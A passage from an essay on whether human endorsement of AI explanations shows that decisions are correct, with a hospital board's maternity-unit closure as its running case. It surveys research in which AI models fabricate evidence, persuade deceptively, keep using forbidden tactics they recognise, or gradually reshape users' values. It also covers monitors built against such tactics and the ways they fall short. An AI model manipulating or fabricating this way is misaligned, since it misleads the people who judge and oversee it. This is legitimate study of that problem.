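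The false claims do not seem to be what made the explanations persuasive. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. This is still a problem for the board, which would want the best available explanation to be dense with relevant evidence but has no quick way to tell whether such an explanation is accurate or 30% wrong. The experiments concerned political opinions, so they measured how much people changed their views, not whether their new views were correct.

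*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 Americans each rated 20 news headlines or trivia items, saw an AI's verdict on whether each was true, and could then revise their ratings. Half of the verdicts were deceptive, and some participants also saw an explanation for each verdict. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than deceptive verdicts alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. One plausible reason is that an explainer free to depart from the facts has more explanations to choose from. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably less likely to be misled, though illogical explanations were less persuasive.

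The trivia results need some care because at least one example in the paper is mislabelled. It treats the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation became better informed. One bad item would not overturn the general finding.

Fabrication can also emerge without an instruction to deceive. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutor in trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger model played the juror, and the prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for changing the juror's belief in conviction. One model raised that belief from 10% to 59% before training, and from 10% to 96% after. Its fabrications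 rose from about one per trial to more than six. The model failed to identify some of them as false, and training made it worse at doing so. Because the juror was an AI, the exact figures are weak evidence about people, but the experiment shows how readily a reward for changing beliefs can encourage fabrication.

Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds, responding to the reasons they gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. People evidently do respond to good evidence, even on subjects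 where they are reputed to ignore it. But the experimenters had decided which side the AI would take. The board needs an AI that persuades well only when its recommendation is correct, and this experiment did not test for that.

Whether explanations improve judgment seems to depend partly on whether people can check them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw an AI's answer with an explanation scored 72.5%, against 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation reached the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't.

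Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, got a much less hopeful result when they asked 320 people to predict from short profiles whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Explanations did not make people more accurate, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation than when it gave only a prediction. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them overdone. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an explanation, but nobody can deduce from a student's absences and family background whether the student passed. Most of the case for closing the maternity unit likewise can't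 be checked by reasoning from the information given.

### When persuasion is manipulation

Defenders of the constitutive reading need to say which explanations count. The obvious way is to exclude manipulative ones, but then they must say what manipulation is. Suppose the AI argues for closing the unit in one of two ways. It might open with a mother's true account of how her baby died there. Or it might give accurate figures for the complications that closure would prevent, but omit its equally accurate estimate of how many women would give birth on the road.

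The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. On this account, the mother's story is manipulative if it stops the board from thinking, but not if it helps members understand what a complication means and they then weigh it against the other facts. The selective figures are a harder case because they prompt careful reasoning, and a board could deliberate over them at length. Sunstein could reply that deliberating on a skewed selection is not sufficient, but his definition would then need a separate account of which facts people should have.

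Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, define it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. The selective figures fit this definition because the board does not know about the missing estimate. The story seems acceptable because the board can see it, unless the AI chose it because a member had lost a child and the board was unaware of this. But the definition misses some manipulation that is visible, as when a board member recognises an attempt to make them feel guilty and still gives in to it. And an omission is not manipulative merely because the board failed to notice it, since any summary of a million records leaves out nearly all of them.

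The philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the manipulator's own standards for what that person should believe, want or feel. On this account, the story is acceptable if the AI considers the board's grief proportionate, and manipulative if the AI is trying to make a rare event feel common. The selective figures are manipulative if the AI expects births on the road but wants the board to conclude that closure would do no serious harm. This account gives the most sensible verdicts on both cases, but it depends on what the manipulator is trying to do, and an AI might leave out the estimate only because explanations without it scored better in training. The prosecutors that failed to recognise their own fabrications pose a similar problem, since they may have misled the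 juror without violating any standard of their own.

The AI's intention matters less under the evidential reading, because researchers can test a technique on decisions with known outcomes and see whether it raises endorsement of incorrect decisions proportionately more than endorsement of correct ones. Defenders of the constitutive reading have no such test for questions of value.

### Safeguards and how they fail

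A rival AI could tell the board about the births on the road, so an opposing explainer is a good remedy for selective evidence. A large number of claims is harder to deal with. If an explanation contains 22 claims and six are false, a rival rewarded for winning has reason to dispute the other 16 as well, and the board cannot investigate all 22. An opponent also doesn't remove the effects of style, which still swayed human judges in the debates about detective stories.

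Another proposal is to tell the board that the AI is trying to persuade it. The related practice of labelling advice as coming from an AI has more evidence behind it, and Marusich and colleagues report that it tends to reduce trust. Lower trust is useful only if it applies mainly to bad advice. Suppose half of the AI's decisions are correct, and a warning cuts endorsement of correct decisions from 90% to 75% and of incorrect ones from 60% to 50%. An endorsed decision is still 60% likely to be correct, so the warning has not made endorsement more reliable, and the board now refuses more correct decisions. Some persistent disclaimers have done better than this in experiments. But a general warning does not tell the board which claim to doubt, and under the hidden-influence account it could even excuse an influence that works just as well once people know about it.

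*PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. The board could check a citation to a hospital log, but not one to a pattern in a million records.

Developers could avoid the incentive by rewarding accuracy instead of approval. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correct answers, correctness rose and approvals of wrong answers increased much less than under the usual training. But the explanations for the reading questions did not improve, and many judges ended up unsure. Developers could use this method only on decisions they can check, though, and would have to hope that the AI stays honest on the rest.

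Another option is to reward accurate claims or penalise misleading tactics, which doesn't require knowing whether the final decision is correct. Wei and colleagues had a separate model watch for 11 such tactics and deducted reward for each one it found. This cut the number per trial by more than half, but the prosecutors' persuasiveness also improved much less, and distortion was harder to remove than coercion. Training a prosecutor to recognise fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still used misleading tactics about as often as before. The penalties also relied on a fixed list of evidence for each trial, which let the monitor check every claim. An explanation could pass that check and still mislead if its claims were true but selective.

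AI developers also publish rules against manipulation. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude models not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It permits accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. These rules draw on all three accounts of manipulation. They would allow the mother's story if such deaths bear on the decision and the AI does not exaggerate how common they are. The constitution also counts creating false impressions through selective framing as deception, so it would rule out the one-sided figures if the AI meant them to mislead.

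OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the February 2025 version, models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by concealing relevant facts or using selective emphasis. That directly addresses the missing estimate. But a model that has merely learned what wins approval may have no identifiable agenda. Developers can also override many of the Spec's guidelines, so a health service that had already decided on closure might ask the model to argue for it.

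Rules against misleading tactics help only if models keep following them during later training. Wei and colleagues gave some of their prosecutor models definitions of every permitted and forbidden tactic. These models used slightly fewer misleading tactics at first, but soon returned to them when the reward depended only on the juror's belief. They identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning and used them anyway.

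Training an AI on ratings may also remove habits that protect the board. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which prompting people to deliberate made them less likely to accept bad AI advice, though they liked these prompts less. If an AI asked the board to estimate the number of births on the road before showing its own figure, the board might reach better verdicts but give lower ratings, and training would then teach the AI to stop asking.

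## When the AI has shaped the judge's values

An AI can change the health board's verdict on the maternity unit without misleading anyone about it. Suppose the board has used the same AI for a year to plan rotas, budgets and repairs. Its reports were all accurate, but they ranked the options by complications prevented per pound, because the board had rated such reports highly. Over the year, the members came to care more about outcomes they could count and less about whether women could give birth near home. The AI now recommends closing the unit and explains why, fairly describing the longer journeys and what the mothers say they would lose. The board endorses the closure, although the same members would have refused a year earlier after hearing the same explanation.

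A rival AI could correct a false figure or supply a missing one, but this explanation has neither fault. It also satisfies the premise that explaining does not create the endorsement, because the board's standards changed before the AI began explaining. On the evidential reading, the endorsement is weaker evidence than before if the board's new standards are worse than its old ones, and stronger evidence if they are better. Defenders of the constitutive reading have to say whether a judge in the right conditions would have spent that year with the AI.

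### A reward function that moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. They began with the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an AI that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues added a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state" and let the AI's actions affect it:

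T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of the world's next state, s, and the person's next state, θ, given their present states and the AI's action, a. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can score differently before and after the person changes. Because θ includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, the model does not separate changed values from false beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on this model and gives beliefs their own variable.

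A small case shows the incentive. Plan A keeps the unit open with more night staff, and plan B closes it.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the board's values today | 8 | 5 |
| Score by its values after influence | 2 | 9 |

If the AI leaves the board's values alone, the best it can do is propose A and score 8. If it changes them and then proposes B, it scores 9. An AI that maximizes endorsement at the time of asking will therefore change the board's values.

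Only the training process ever compares that 8 with that 9. The influence makes things worse by today's values, since the board ends up with a plan worth 5 instead of 8, but it is a great improvement by the later values, from 2 to 9. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no course of action is best under every set of values the person could come to have.

We can't tell from the numbers which values should prevail. The table would look the same whether the board's scores changed because it grew indifferent to frightened women on long drives or because it finally took seriously a risk it had ignored out of loyalty to a popular unit. Carroll and colleagues make this point by attaching different stories to the same mathematical structure. Influence seems sinister in some of the stories and welcome in others.

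Influence may also lower approval before raising it. Suppose the board makes one decision a month and takes six months to change, and during that time it scores the AI's proposals 3 instead of 8. The AI loses 30 points over the six months and gains one point a month afterwards, so influence raises its total score only if it plans more than 36 months ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a general result for two sets of values and a change that cannot be undone. An AI that plans far enough ahead will influence the judge if the long-run average score afterwards is higher than the best average without influence.

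Developers can't avoid the problem just by giving the system a short planning horizon. Clickbait gets attention immediately but loses trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

### Whose scores to use

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's values can change. They found that each one either rewards some unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction. Four of the standards in the next table correspond to these objectives. Their model cannot directly express the last standard, approval in advance. The table assumes that leaving the unit as it is would score 6 by today's values and 4 by the later ones.

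| Standard | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| Initial values | Propose plan A |
| Final values | Influence the board, then propose plan B |
| Both at once | Leave the unit as it is |
| Values the board would have had without the AI | Propose plan A, if those values would have stayed the same |
| Influence approved in advance | Propose plan A, unless the board agreed beforehand to the change |

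Using the board's initial values as the standard prevents a year of slanted reports from influencing the judgment, but it also preserves any mistakes in those values. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained on his initial values. If he initially approved of his unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

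The standard also does not rule out influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI helps him become one, and living as a poet makes him hate it. By his initial values, the AI should still keep pushing him to be a poet.

If a person's final values are the standard for judging an AI's decision, the AI can do anything to that person as long as it also changes them enough to approve. The standard is still attractive because people often understand a decision better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows them to him, he becomes a believer, wants more, and approves of everything that happened. Carroll and colleagues regard ordinary RLHF as close to this standard, since raters judge an answer after reading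 it and may already have been swayed by it.

Kanwal and Tran nonetheless define reflective endorsement this way. Their condition is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where τ is the whole history of the interaction, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it, D measures how dissatisfied the person then is with what happened, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. Bob passes with a D of zero. They chose a single end date for simplicity and mention judging over a period instead. A date well after the AI had gone would catch changes that wear off, but not ones that last.

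Besides this condition, Kanwal and Tran require that the AI not increase factual error. That requirement doesn't help here because they don't count moral disagreement as factual error. A more relevant constraint limits how far and how fast the person's preferences may move from a baseline, such as the preferences the person would have developed with minimal intervention.

In the small case, suppose influence moves both scores toward their later values at the same rate. When the change is 30% complete, both plans score 6.2, and any further influence makes the board prefer B. An AI that optimizes only for a high score gains nothing by stopping there, because B doesn't score above the original 8 until the change is more than 75% complete. Limiting the change to half would remove that AI's incentive to influence the board, but it would not stop an AI whose goal is to close the unit.

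A limit on how far values may move also treats good and bad changes alike. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI act only when the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values. Among the options that pass, the AI must pick one that no other beats by one set of values without doing worse by another. In the small case, plan A fails because it scores 2 by the later values, against 4 for doing nothing. Plan B fails because it scores 5 by today's values, against 6 for doing nothing. The unit therefore stays as it is, and the extra complications continue.

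The rule counts every set of values the AI could produce, including ones it never does. If the right sequence of reports could make the board care only about money, that hypothetical board can veto the night staff. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues concede this, but reply that if an AI has no clearly good action available, its developers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

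One standard is to judge the AI's decisions by the values people would have held without its influence. This lets people change their minds at their own pace and excludes any changes the AI caused. But a board under constant pressure to save money might have grown callous without the AI, which would then have to serve those callous values. The standard also gives the AI no credit for improving people's values, even though a tutor or therapist who doesn't change what someone cares about may have failed.

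Nobody can observe the values the board would have had without the AI. Researchers could follow similar boards that did not use it, but this would give them the average values of those boards rather than the values these particular members would have had.

**Approval in advance.** This standard allows an AI to change people's values only if they approved the change beforehand. A board might ask the AI to help it take rural women more seriously, and then welcome the change. This seems the most respectful of the five standards. One difficulty is that people can't approve a change they haven't thought of, so the standard would forbid an AI from passing on a mother's letter that unexpectedly altered how a board member saw the question.

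The approval itself may also need correcting. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. She would gladly authorise an AI to remove them. Friedman thinks she may be more autonomous if she keeps the wish and gives up the ideal of obedience.

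### Preferences that fit what is on offer

Some changes in values need no persuasion. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe adaptive preferences. The fox can't reach the grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. His preference changes because he can't get the grapes, not because he has learned anything about them.

An AI that controls which options people see could have the same effect. If legibility training has taught it to leave out plans for small units because those plans are hard to justify, board members may say after a few years that they never much cared for such units. Their endorsement of a closure would then partly reflect the AI's choices about what to show them, even if every explanation had been fair and nobody had argued against small units.

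Adapting to circumstances is not always a fault. A woman who can't have a home birth may deliberately learn to value what a hospital offers. Elster called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy, but Colburn finds that Elster's ways of distinguishing it from sour grapes don't work. A preference isn't sour grapes just because the person was unaware of the process that formed it, since hunger and tiredness also arise without conscious planning. Friedman's case shows that a change can serve a higher-order preference and still not count as character planning.

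Colburn instead blames covert influence, in which the person is necessarily unaware of what explains their preference. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach. To test the board for such influence, someone could show the members the year's reports, point out that none of them measured closeness to home, and ask whether they still think closeness matters so little. If their new view depended on not noticing the omission, it should weaken.

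The test would catch some of the influence that the other standards miss, and the board could run it without first deciding which of its values were correct. But it would not catch all of it, because someone like Bob may know that an AI introduced him to conspiracy theories and be grateful for it.

### Paternalism without the lies

An AI might defend its influence by predicting that the board will eventually approve. The city-planning AI that Shah and colleagues describe could use this defence for the polls it fabricates to support its uniform neighbourhoods. One cause they suggest is that training occasionally rewarded the AI for changing people's minds. They also suggest that its goal was to get a particular plan adopted, rather than to build a city that people want.

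That AI is easy to condemn because of the fabricated polls. Suppose instead that it publishes honest polls, answers every complaint, and spends ten years designing parks, schools and news feeds that lead residents to like uniformity. Its prediction that they would come to agree is now true, because it made them agree. But the claim that people would agree if they knew better is supposed to be about information they lack, and these residents' tastes have changed without their gaining any relevant information.

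An appeal to hypothetical endorsement therefore has to specify how the person would get from their present view to the imagined one. If the AI may do anything it can to change their view, a capable enough AI could claim that they would endorse almost any plan. Limiting the change to what they would think after learning more facts makes the claim much harder to abuse, but it leaves out most of the ways people come to have better values, such as friendship, grief and looking after someone.

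### Why the AI can't just ask

Simply asking the board which kinds of influence it considers acceptable may not work, for reasons Carlsmith gives in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Some forms of influence may be too complicated for people to understand, and in other cases there may be no time to ask. The deepest difficulty arises when the AI can predict that asking one way will get answer A and asking another way will get answer B, because how it chooses to ask then determines the answer.

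Suppose the AI wants to know whether it may keep ranking options by complications prevented. It could ask whether the board would like help focusing on patient safety, and expect a yes. It could also ask whether the board minds becoming less attentive to what local women say they want, and expect a no. It could then ask which of the two questions is fairer, but it can also predict how the wording of that question would affect the answer, and the same problem arises for any further question it asks.

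Presentation effects cause trouble even when the explainer doesn't know about them. Carlsmith adds that the explainer can foresee them, so it can't excuse itself by saying it merely picked some reasonable wording. Tossing a coin between X and Y would stop the AI from selecting the answer, but would leave the answer to chance. The board could agree on the wording before the AI arrived, which would give it a usable rule without showing that the rule was right.

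The regress matters only where the answer depends on how the question is presented. If the board would object to secret drugs in its coffee regardless of how the question was put, the AI can ask safely. Carlsmith agrees that cases such as direct brainwashing are obvious, but worries about less obvious ones, such as emotional rhetoric. An AI that can predict people far better than a parent can predict a child would constantly face these less obvious cases.

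Carlsmith proposes building AIs that are able and disposed to extend the human concept of manipulation to new cases as people would on reflection. The AI would then judge what counts as manipulation instead of the board, and someone would still have to check that it had judged well. A reader of the essay objected that human evaluations don't seem safe to rely on when a superhuman system is optimizing against them. Carlsmith accepts that the problem can't wait for better AI, since the AIs that help with the research may be able to manipulate the researchers.

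### Looking for it in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such changes among people who use Anthropic's Claude. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that kept them from reading private text. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not authentically their own, or act against their own values.

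Most of these ratings measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. A conversation had severe potential for distorting values if, for example, the user systematically left moral judgments to the AI. Users often asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude sometimes answered by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Pushback was rare. For each of the three dangers, severe potential appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of them.

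The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

| What happened | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| User adopted a false belief | 0.048% | 720 |
| User acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| User adopted a value judgment that was not their own | None detected | 0 |

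Finding no cases in 1.5 million conversations would, by the 3/n rule, put the true rate below about one in 500,000, but only for cases the method could detect. The method examined each conversation alone, so it could not detect a change that took months, and it relied on the user recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. Someone who realised a year later that they had left a partner on Claude's advice would not appear in the data. Sharma and colleagues say the absence of detected cases is not evidence that none occurred.

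In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, they report that conversations with realised distortion of value judgments received fewer thumbs-up than average. The classifiers must therefore have flagged some cases in that sample, which also complicates the finding of zero cases, although people who rate conversations are not typical users and the classifiers make mistakes.

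A search for regret will miss the most complete changes, because people judge a change by the values they end up with, so Bob would never complain. Even when users adopted false beliefs and others could see the error, most kept believing them and expressed no regret. We would expect to find no regretted values if Claude had changed nobody's values, but also if it had changed some people's so thoroughly that they were content.

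The ratings give some reason to think training could encourage such influence, since conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers got more thumbs-up than average. However, when Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model to select the highest-scoring responses to 360 artificial prompts, disempowering answers did not become much more or less common.

A health service could run a more direct test on its own board. Before the AI arrives, each member would record how many longer journeys they would accept to prevent one complication, and answer a few invented cases. They and the members of a similar board without the AI would answer the same questions again every six months. When a closure came up, a panel that had never worked with the AI would hear the same explanation as the board. If the panel rejected the closure and the board endorsed it, the board's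 year with the AI might explain the difference. The board would still have to work out whether that year had improved its judgment or made it worse.

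## Decisions that change the person who must endorse them

An AI's influence can change a judge's values before a decision comes up. Some decisions also change the judge afterwards, even if the explainer is perfectly honest. Philosophers call a decision a transformative choice when it changes what a person values or can know in ways they can't fully grasp beforehand.

### What no explanation can convey

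In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that Dracula has invited someone to become a vampire. This person has toured castles in Romania and questioned Dracula's minions, who all recommend accepting. A friend who has already accepted was at first put off by the thought of drinking blood, but is now sure that this person would be happy as a vampire too. When pressed to explain, the friend says that only a vampire can understand the value of being one.

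Someone deciding whether to have a first child is in much the same position, according to Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*. The argument has five steps:

1. People usually make this choice by imagining what having a child would be like for them.
2. Nobody can know what it is like before having one.
3. Without knowing what it is like, they can't assign it even an approximate value.
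4. A rational choice weighs the value of each outcome by its probability.
5. A choice made by imagining parenthood is therefore not rational, whether the person decides for or against.

Paul supports the second step with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but she learns something new when she first sees red. David Lewis similarly argued that telling someone Vegemite tastes a little like Marmite is useless if they have tried neither. Paul thinks babysitting a niece teaches people how to change a nappy, but not what having their own child is like.

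Rules for choosing under uncertainty don't avoid the problem. One such rule is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. To use it, a person deciding whether to have a child must know how bad the worst version of parenthood would be for them, and they can't learn that from being told it would be "awful".

Paul allows one exception, in which a perfect physical duplicate of you has a child and then tells you what value to put on being a parent, so that you can choose rationally. Paul sets this aside as science fiction, but it matters for the endorsement criterion because an explainer could supply the same value if they could predict your reaction as accurately as the duplicate could report it. You still wouldn't know what parenthood is like.

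### Ignorance and changed values

Tasting Vegemite teaches people something new but rarely changes what they care about, while having a child often does both. Values can also change when there is little left to learn. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind being a little lazy, but she expects that the army would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would come to value those traits. She can understand both outlooks well enough, so a better explanation wouldn't settle which one she should use to judge the decision.

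Both problems affect the vampire's friend, who can't describe his new life and judges it by a vampire's values. A woman expecting her first baby faces milder forms of both when a health service asks whether she would accept a longer drive during labour in exchange for a lower risk. She doesn't know what labour will be like, and she may weigh the drive and the risk differently once she has a child.

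### Verdicts before and after

When a decision changes a person's values, whether they endorse it can depend on when they are asked. *Big Decisions* (Ullmann-Margalit, 2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He now approved of being the kind of person he had not wanted to become. Ullmann-Margalit asks who should judge whether he chose correctly, and on whose behalf.

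A decision can also change a person in a way that makes her regret it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Cheragh, who is considering writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman adds a promise. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants when his father dies. Only his wife Anna can cancel it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse, which is puzzling because people can normally release others from promises made to them. He argues that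 the older Pyotr cannot release Anna because he is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the one she made the promise to.

Part of the example's appeal may come from sympathy with the younger Pyotr's politics. Suppose instead that he was a selfish young man who feared becoming generous and made Anna promise to withhold the land from the peasants. Far fewer readers would want her to keep that promise, although Pyotr's values would have changed just as much. If the two Pyotrs are like different people, as Parfit's explanation holds, it is also unclear why the younger one may use the original document to give away land that the older one would otherwise own.

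### Being glad afterwards

Harman thinks it is often, but not always, sound to defer to one's later self, who has had the experience. If she knows that she will be glad tomorrow that she worked on a paper instead of going to a film, she has a good reason to work. A fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should have a baby, because she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman agrees with this prediction but still thinks the girl should wait.

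Harman denies that love would distort the young mother's judgment. The mother could admit that things would have gone better if she had waited, yet reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. Her love for the child makes this preference reasonable, but before she conceives there is no child to love. Harman therefore rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, under which people should adopt a preference now if they reasonably expect to hold it later, when it will be reasonable and they will be no worse at judging. A similar principle might hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, while what it is reasonable to want can depend on whom a person loves.

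Harman also applies the argument to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby and are later glad they did. Unlike the case of the fourteen-year-old, this example relies partly on her claim that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, which many deaf advocates reject.

On the evidential reading, the girl's later gladness counts for little, because she would also have been glad if she had waited and had a different child in her twenties. The strength of the feeling is also poor evidence. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely cope. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but she would be far more glad to have had that child than to have prudently decided against it.

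Harman still counts expecting to be glad later as good evidence when nothing defeats it. Her defeaters include misleading information, attachment to someone, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. At least one of the last two is likely in many transformative choices, so later endorsement is often weak evidence when the person judging beforehand most needs guidance.

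### Other people's experience

A prospective parent can at least ask other parents. Pettigrew suggests treating one's own future values as another uncertain fact and estimating them from testimony. In his made-up figures, 10% of parents give parenthood a value of 10, 60% give it 3 and 30% give it −12. Its expected value is then

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If remaining childless has a value of 0, it comes out slightly ahead in the calculation, even though 70% of parents would rate parenthood higher. Counting endorsements would give the opposite answer, because a count leaves out how badly things go for the other 30%.

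Paul doubts that individuals can learn from the available statistics which group they would join. She also thinks that relying on statistics would alienate people from their own choices. For example, Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, would have to ignore this belief because of an average. Pettigrew replies that Sally would use the average as evidence about her own values, unlike someone who adopts the majority's moral views for lack of courage.

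He also discusses an objection from Sarah Moss, who holds that rational decisions require probabilities that amount to knowledge. Sally may be unable to rule out that she belongs to a smaller group whose experience is quite different. Moss's standard seems too strict, since people sensibly buy insurance without ruling out every such group.

Testimony is therefore a good remedy for ignorance, but it doesn't solve the problem of changed values. Parents judge parenthood by the values they have as parents. If every vampire is delighted to be one, a person offered the chance to become a vampire can expect to be delighted too. But that doesn't mean someone who now loves sunlight and hates the thought of drinking blood should want to become someone who enjoys being a vampire.

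### Choosing in order to find out

Paul herself proposes choosing for the sake of discovery. Before having a child, people can answer whether they want to find out what parenthood is like and who they will become, instead of trying to predict whether they will enjoy it.

Pettigrew objects that Paul's proposal doesn't solve the original problem. Someone deciding whether to try durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, may care about whether they will like the taste as well as about discovering it. Paul's proposal avoids the unknown value of the taste by ignoring it, but one could just as well ignore everything except the moral value of eating durian. Discovery is also little help in choosing between two unfamiliar lives, such as emigrating alone or staying to have a child, because both would be revealing. Endorsing a decision on these grounds shows that a person wants to find out what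 happens, not that the decision is correct.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the group, using its own beliefs about the world but a weighted average of all the selves' values.

His example is Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Suppose her past and present selves give police work a value of 2 and conservation work a value of 6. Conservation work would leave her values unchanged. Police training would teach her to value conformity, and her future self would then give police work a value of 18. If that future self has weight α, and the past and present selves share the rest, the two careers score

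Police = 2(1 − α) + 18α = 2 + 16α

Conservation = 6

| Weight of the future self | Police | Conservation | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 25% | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 33% | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | Police |

Counting all three selves equally would have Aneri join the police. Pettigrew rejects equal weights because they make it too easy to abandon one's values. Someone in an oppressive society might get a higher score by learning to like the oppression than by reducing it. He would give more weight to selves whose relevant values are close to the present self's, and to those who share more of its memories and beliefs. Past selves may also deserve weight for sacrifices that benefited the present one. These considerations don't determine exact weights, so even if an explainer showed Aneri the whole calculation, she would still have to decide whether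 her future self deserves 20% or 30%. The calculation also assumes that different selves can measure their values on a common scale, which some philosophers doubt.

Pettigrew goes further than Harman and argues that "I'll be glad I did it" always rests on the wrong comparison. He imagines a restaurant with two menus. On the first, diners take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then they eat the sorbet. On the second, they take a pill that makes them hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and then they eat the ice cream. Diners who choose the first menu will love their dessert but wish they had ice cream. Those who choose the second will hate their dessert but be glad they avoided the sorbet. A test based on which dessert diners prefer afterwards would therefore favor the second menu, even though it is the worse dinner.

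### Gradual change

Ullmann-Margalit doubts that standard decision theory covers such choices. She compares the theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She calls knowingly facing a big, self-transforming decision "opting", and distinguishes it from converting and drifting. People who drift move into a new life step by step without treating it as a big decision. The endorsement criterion could easily miss drifting, because someone might endorse every step without considering the whole change.

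In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can also change gradually on purpose. A student may take a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She knows she can't yet fully appreciate her reason for taking the class, and she hopes to understand it better as she learns. Callard calls such reasons proleptic. The student's endorsement is provisional at first and can become better informed.

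This account works well for learning to love music or growing into parenthood over several years. It works less well for becoming a vampire, because a single bite leaves no time to learn. It also doesn't guarantee that the new values are better, since a cult recruit may find that the cult's teachings make more sense each month. But it suggests asking for endorsement at several points while the person can still turn back.

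### What the criterion could require

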